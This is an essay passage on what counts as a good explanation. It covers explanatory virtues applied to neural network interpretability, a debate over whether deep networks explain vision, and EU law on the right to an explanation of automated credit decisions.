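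Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of explanatory virtues, which they take from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. Some virtues concern how well the explanation E fits the data. Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability that E gives to the observations x used to develop it, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new ones. Others reward an explanation for connecting observations:

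co-explanation = log [P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose an explanation E predicts that a classifier will give two photographs of the same scene the same label, with "wolf" and "husky" equally likely. If both are labelled "wolf", that pair has a probability of 1/2 under E, compared with 1/4 if the labels were independent. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An explanation that treats the two labels as independent would score 0.

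They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit to it would increase

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complicated the explanation is. Someone who holds that the wolf classifier detects muzzles could add an exception for every photograph that contradicts this. Each exception improves the fit, but it also makes the explanation more complicated, and it is unlikely to help with the next photograph.

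Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list to the full record of a network's calculations for a given input, the equivalent of the printout for the wolf classifier.

| Virtue | What it requires | Full record of the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | A chain of causes from input to output | Yes |
| Accuracy | A good fit with the observations | Yes |
| Precision | Definite predictions that rule things out | Yes |
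| Falsifiability | Predictions that could turn out wrong | Yes |
| Consistency | No contradictions | Yes |
| Use of background knowledge | Attention to what is already likely | No |
| Simplicity | A short description | No |
| Co-explanation and unification | One account of many observations | No |
| Fruitfulness | Successful new predictions | No |
| Hard to vary | Every part matters | No |
| Lawfulness | General laws or principles | No |

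They conclude that the record is a valid explanation but not a good one, and that simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most. This is a useful middle position between Erasmus and colleagues, who count such a record as an explanation, and people who say it explains nothing.

Some of the scores are debatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the record full marks for accuracy because it represents the model completely, but mark it down for fruitfulness because it makes no new predictions. But a record of one calculation does not represent the whole model. If we include all the weights and the rules for using them, anyone with a computer can run the calculation on a new photograph and predict the output perfectly, so the explanation is very fruitful by their formula. It fails because of its audience's limits, since people cannot use it without a computer.

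A simpler explanation of a trained network may not be more likely to be true. Cao and Yamins expect evolution and training to produce complicated systems, and a short account of such a system may be short because it is wrong. Simplicity still makes an explanation easier to use, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have not settled on how to measure simplicity.

In their assessment, circuit research does well on causes and falsifiability but badly on unification, co-explanation and general laws, because most studies describe one circuit at a time. They have a similar worry about cataloguing all the features in a network, which they compare to naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved.

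Some researchers are hopeful about compact proofs, a way to score explanations of a network's mechanism. They use the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the network on every possible input would also prove this, but the proof would be enormously long. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with a bound that is nearly as high, so the score depends on both the explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. Nobody has yet obtained useful bounds this way for much larger networks.

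### Whether a network explains the visual system

The same confusion over standards affects neuroscience. After a 2024 workshop in Paris, a group of philosophers and neuroscientists, including Colaço and Poldrack, wrote *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, which gives five guidelines for arguing about whether deep networks explain vision. They think the question has no useful answer until people make it more specific.

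The first guideline is to define "explanation". One neuroscientist may reject a network because it doesn't give an accurate account of causes, while another accepts it because it improves our understanding. The second is to specify what the network is supposed to explain, since a model of how people recognise objects need not explain colour vision. If a network relies on texture where people rely on shape, that counts against it as a model of how people sort objects into categories, but not against every use of networks in vision science.

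The third guideline is that researchers should say which features of the model they attribute to the brain. Nobody thinks a brain area has the same number of neurons as a network layer has units. A researcher may claim that both process images in a similar series of stages without claiming that the brain learns as the network did. Critics should then test the claim about stages. Sexton and Love's finding that even early visual areas worked best in late layers is evidence against it.

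According to the fourth guideline, models are partial, so it makes more sense to ask how much a network explains than whether it explains. Neuroscientists use several models to explain a nerve impulse, including models of the cell membrane's channels and equations for its voltage. Similarly, a network might capture the order of the stages in vision but get the processing at each stage wrong.

The last guideline, on intelligibility, matters most for the dispute between Buckner and his rivals. Colaço and colleagues say that intelligibility comes in degrees, depends on the audience and changes over time. People who train networks every day find them less mysterious than outsiders do, and ideas that one generation of scientists found unintelligible have become basic to a later generation's work. Anyone who says a network is too unintelligible to explain anything should therefore say who cannot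 understand it and how much understanding they require.

Researchers should also say whether the difficulty lies in understanding the network or in understanding its match to the brain. They usually make that match by fitting weighted sums of activations to brain recordings, and even someone who understood every unit might not know what the fitted sum meant. Studying the network more closely would therefore help explain the network, but not necessarily the match. In *MAPS*, for example, a network's attribution map can pick out pixels that help people recognise an object without showing what the brain does with them.

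The guidelines do not specify which definition of explanation is right or how much intelligibility is enough, so a researcher whose network fails a demanding standard can switch to an easier one and still report that the network explains vision. Researchers could prevent this by stating their standard, and the features they attribute to the brain, before they run the experiment.

### What European law requires

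Courts must set a standard for explanations themselves rather than leave the choice to each researcher. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what explanation a company owes someone whom a program has assessed. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the ruling, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court handling her case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

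An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a whole year.

The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The full printout that Erasmus and colleagues accept as an explanation would therefore not meet the legal requirement.

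This ruling requires the company to explain what caused its decision, in terms that the person affected can understand. The explanation must describe what the company actually did with the data, so a plausible story about how lenders usually judge risk would not be enough. The right to an explanation does not require the company to prove that its decision was correct. The Court wanted people to be able to contest a decision, and they need to know its causes before they can argue that these were bad reasons.

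The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the interventionist idea of explanation, and a company can test it by running its program again. But one changed case may not be very informative. As Buijsman describes Woodward's account, an explanation gives a general relationship between a factor and the outcome, so that someone can work out what would happen in a range of cases. Van der Waa and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution, because counterfactual explanations helped people no more than having no explanation did.

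CK would also find it hard to check whether the company's account was true. A company that claims the relevant information is a trade secret must disclose it to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. Zednik had suggested that society might sometimes have to rely on expert witnesses when individuals cannot understand a program. The ruling allows experts to check an explanation, but the company must still give the customer one she can understand.

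The EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if it involved a high-risk AI system. The organisation that used the system, rather than the one that built it, has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists assessing whether someone is creditworthy as a high-risk use.

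This requires both causes and reasons. The system's role is a causal question of whether its score settled the outcome or was one of several things an employee considered. The main elements of the decision will often include the employee's reasons. Employees may sincerely leave out something that influenced them, such as the score itself, so an organisation that only asks staff why they decided may give an inaccurate explanation. It could check their answers by comparing their decisions in similar cases with and without the score.

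Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain for now. In July 2026 the EU published amendments that delayed much of the Act. The EU AI Act's amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 does not appear to be among the exceptions it lists. The exceptions do include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties of those systems' makers and users. For uses such as credit, employment and education, these rules and duties apply only from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so nobody can yet use the right in Article 86. In the meantime, someone refused credit by a fully automated system can rely on the 2025 ruling.
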